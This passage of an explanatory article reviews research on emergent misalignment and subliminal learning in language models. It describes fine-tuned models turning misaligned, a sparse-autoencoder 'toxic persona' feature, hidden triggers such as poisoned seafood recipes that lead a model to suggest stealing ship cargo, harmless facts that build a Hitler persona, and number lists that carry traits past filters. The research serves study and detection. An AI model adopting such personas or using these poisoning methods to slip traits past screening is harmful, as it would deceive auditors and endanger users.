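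To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning. They tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's pattern to the original model's activity and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity. Ten features had the strongest influence both when added and when subtracted.

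The most influential feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on wrong answers makes it more likely to imitate the characters who would give them. Those characters also do other bad things, which would explain why the misalignment spreads.

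The rise in the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from the others without error. When the researchers mixed correct and wrong answers, the behavioural test detected misalignment only once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the programs were bad, but the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%. A team could monitor this feature while training on data it had not fully checked. However, OpenAI's researchers found the feature because they already knew which behaviour to look for, and an unknown fault might involve different features.

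### Quick repairs and hidden triggers

The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on the usual questions. Wang and colleagues continued training the model that had learned from 6,000 flawed programs, this time on secure ones. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure programs.

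*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast repairs but attributes them largely to a surface pattern in the data, a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

A repaired model may still misbehave in situations that resemble the harmful data. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes this happening with mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In one experiment, the team trained a model on recipes. The meat recipes were normal, but the fish and seafood recipes, which were fewer, included a poisonous ingredient without saying so. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Seafood and harmful answers always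 appeared together in the training data, and a safety test with no questions about the sea would have missed the problem. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of harmful data.

### Harmless facts that add up

In another experiment that Evans describes, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 answers to harmless personal questions, such as which music it liked. Each answer would suit many people, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. A careful expert could have found the flawed programs and the poisonous recipes, but these answers contained nothing harmful to find. The trained model gave Hitler's name as its own and expressed his views on politics, which the training data did not mention.

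The model used its knowledge from pretraining to fill in what the examples left out. A filter that judges examples one at a time would pass all 90. A person who read them together might guess that they describe Hitler, because he is so well known, but the same method also worked with early American presidents, whom fewer readers would recognise.

The researchers planned that experiment, but they found a similar effect by accident. They had trained a model to answer with bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. The model began to answer as if it were still the 19th century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing outdated views about women. This happened with some language models but not others, and the researchers don't yet know why. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety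 screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues studied what they called subliminal learning in a 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in 2026. Their fine-tuning data, unlike the facts about Hitler, contained nothing for an auditor to interpret. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered its output and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what was left.

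According to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, the news agency EFE's report on the study, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

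The preference for owls passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but number lists from a GPT model did not pass it to a Llama model. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers did not contain a hidden reference to owls that people had overlooked. Models from different companies learn from similar text, so they should know the same associations, and such a reference should have worked on the Llama model too.

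A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose that a small change Δ to the base model's weights produces the teacher. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student starts from the same base model and takes one small step to reduce its squared error in copying the teacher. That step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

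Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖².

This is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst not at all, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee does not hold if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls.

The argument covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the whole process in a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It then recognised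 55% of handwritten digits, though it had never trained on one. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that would also have improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, while the student copied the extra outputs just as well.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces most of the effect in larger language models to one direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in this direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Other models represent the same animal differently, which would explain why the preference rarely transfers between different models.

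### How far the effect reaches

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, student models picked up the preference most strongly with a medium number of additional weights, and not at all when the researchers trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the instructions that came with each prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the instructions matched those used in training and in 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

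Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found the effect under broader conditions, including when they trained a whole model and between models with different starting points. Most of their tests used Pythia, a family of small open models. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose in those runs.

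| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, though sharing one made it much stronger in Pythia models. In OLMo models, however, pairs that shared only their starting weights did no better than pairs that shared only their pretraining data. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished lists of numbers, pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage.

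Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Training on these lists transferred 40 to 92% of the preference in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo. An auditor could therefore sometimes detect that a dataset is unusual by counting how often each number appears, but could not tell from the counts alone that the data would make a model prefer owls.

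### The same data in eight models

Emergent misalignment is also harder to measure than the models' striking answers make it seem. In most studies, researchers ask a small set of questions and use a language model to judge the replies. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such research needs stronger evidence before anyone bases decisions about deployment or regulation on it.

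The judge may mark answers as misaligned when they have some other fault. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that the usual judge had marked as misaligned. A model trained on fiction had answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and one trained on database queries had replied in code. These models had carried over the style of their training data. When the judge was given a description of that data and told to ignore such cases, it marked fewer answers as misaligned. One of the original study's authors replied that the problem affects comparisons of the effect's strength between models more than the question of whether the effect exists.

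Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made such a comparison with a stricter test. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

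(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. Harmless versions of the datasets, with the same prompts and good answers, had almost no effect. The misalignment was therefore real, but a single rate described it poorly. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions from the original study, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour. On those questions, the models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero, although their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18.

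The models also differed greatly. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Size did not explain the differences. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because its results on general tests fell by almost seven points. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method barely affected Qwen3.8, whose unusual design left much of the network out of the fine-tuning. If so, another method might misalign it with the same data.

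All eight models received the same examples, so an auditor who had read every one still could not have predicted which models they would change. That depended on what each model had learned before and on how the researchers trained it, which can't be learned from the examples.
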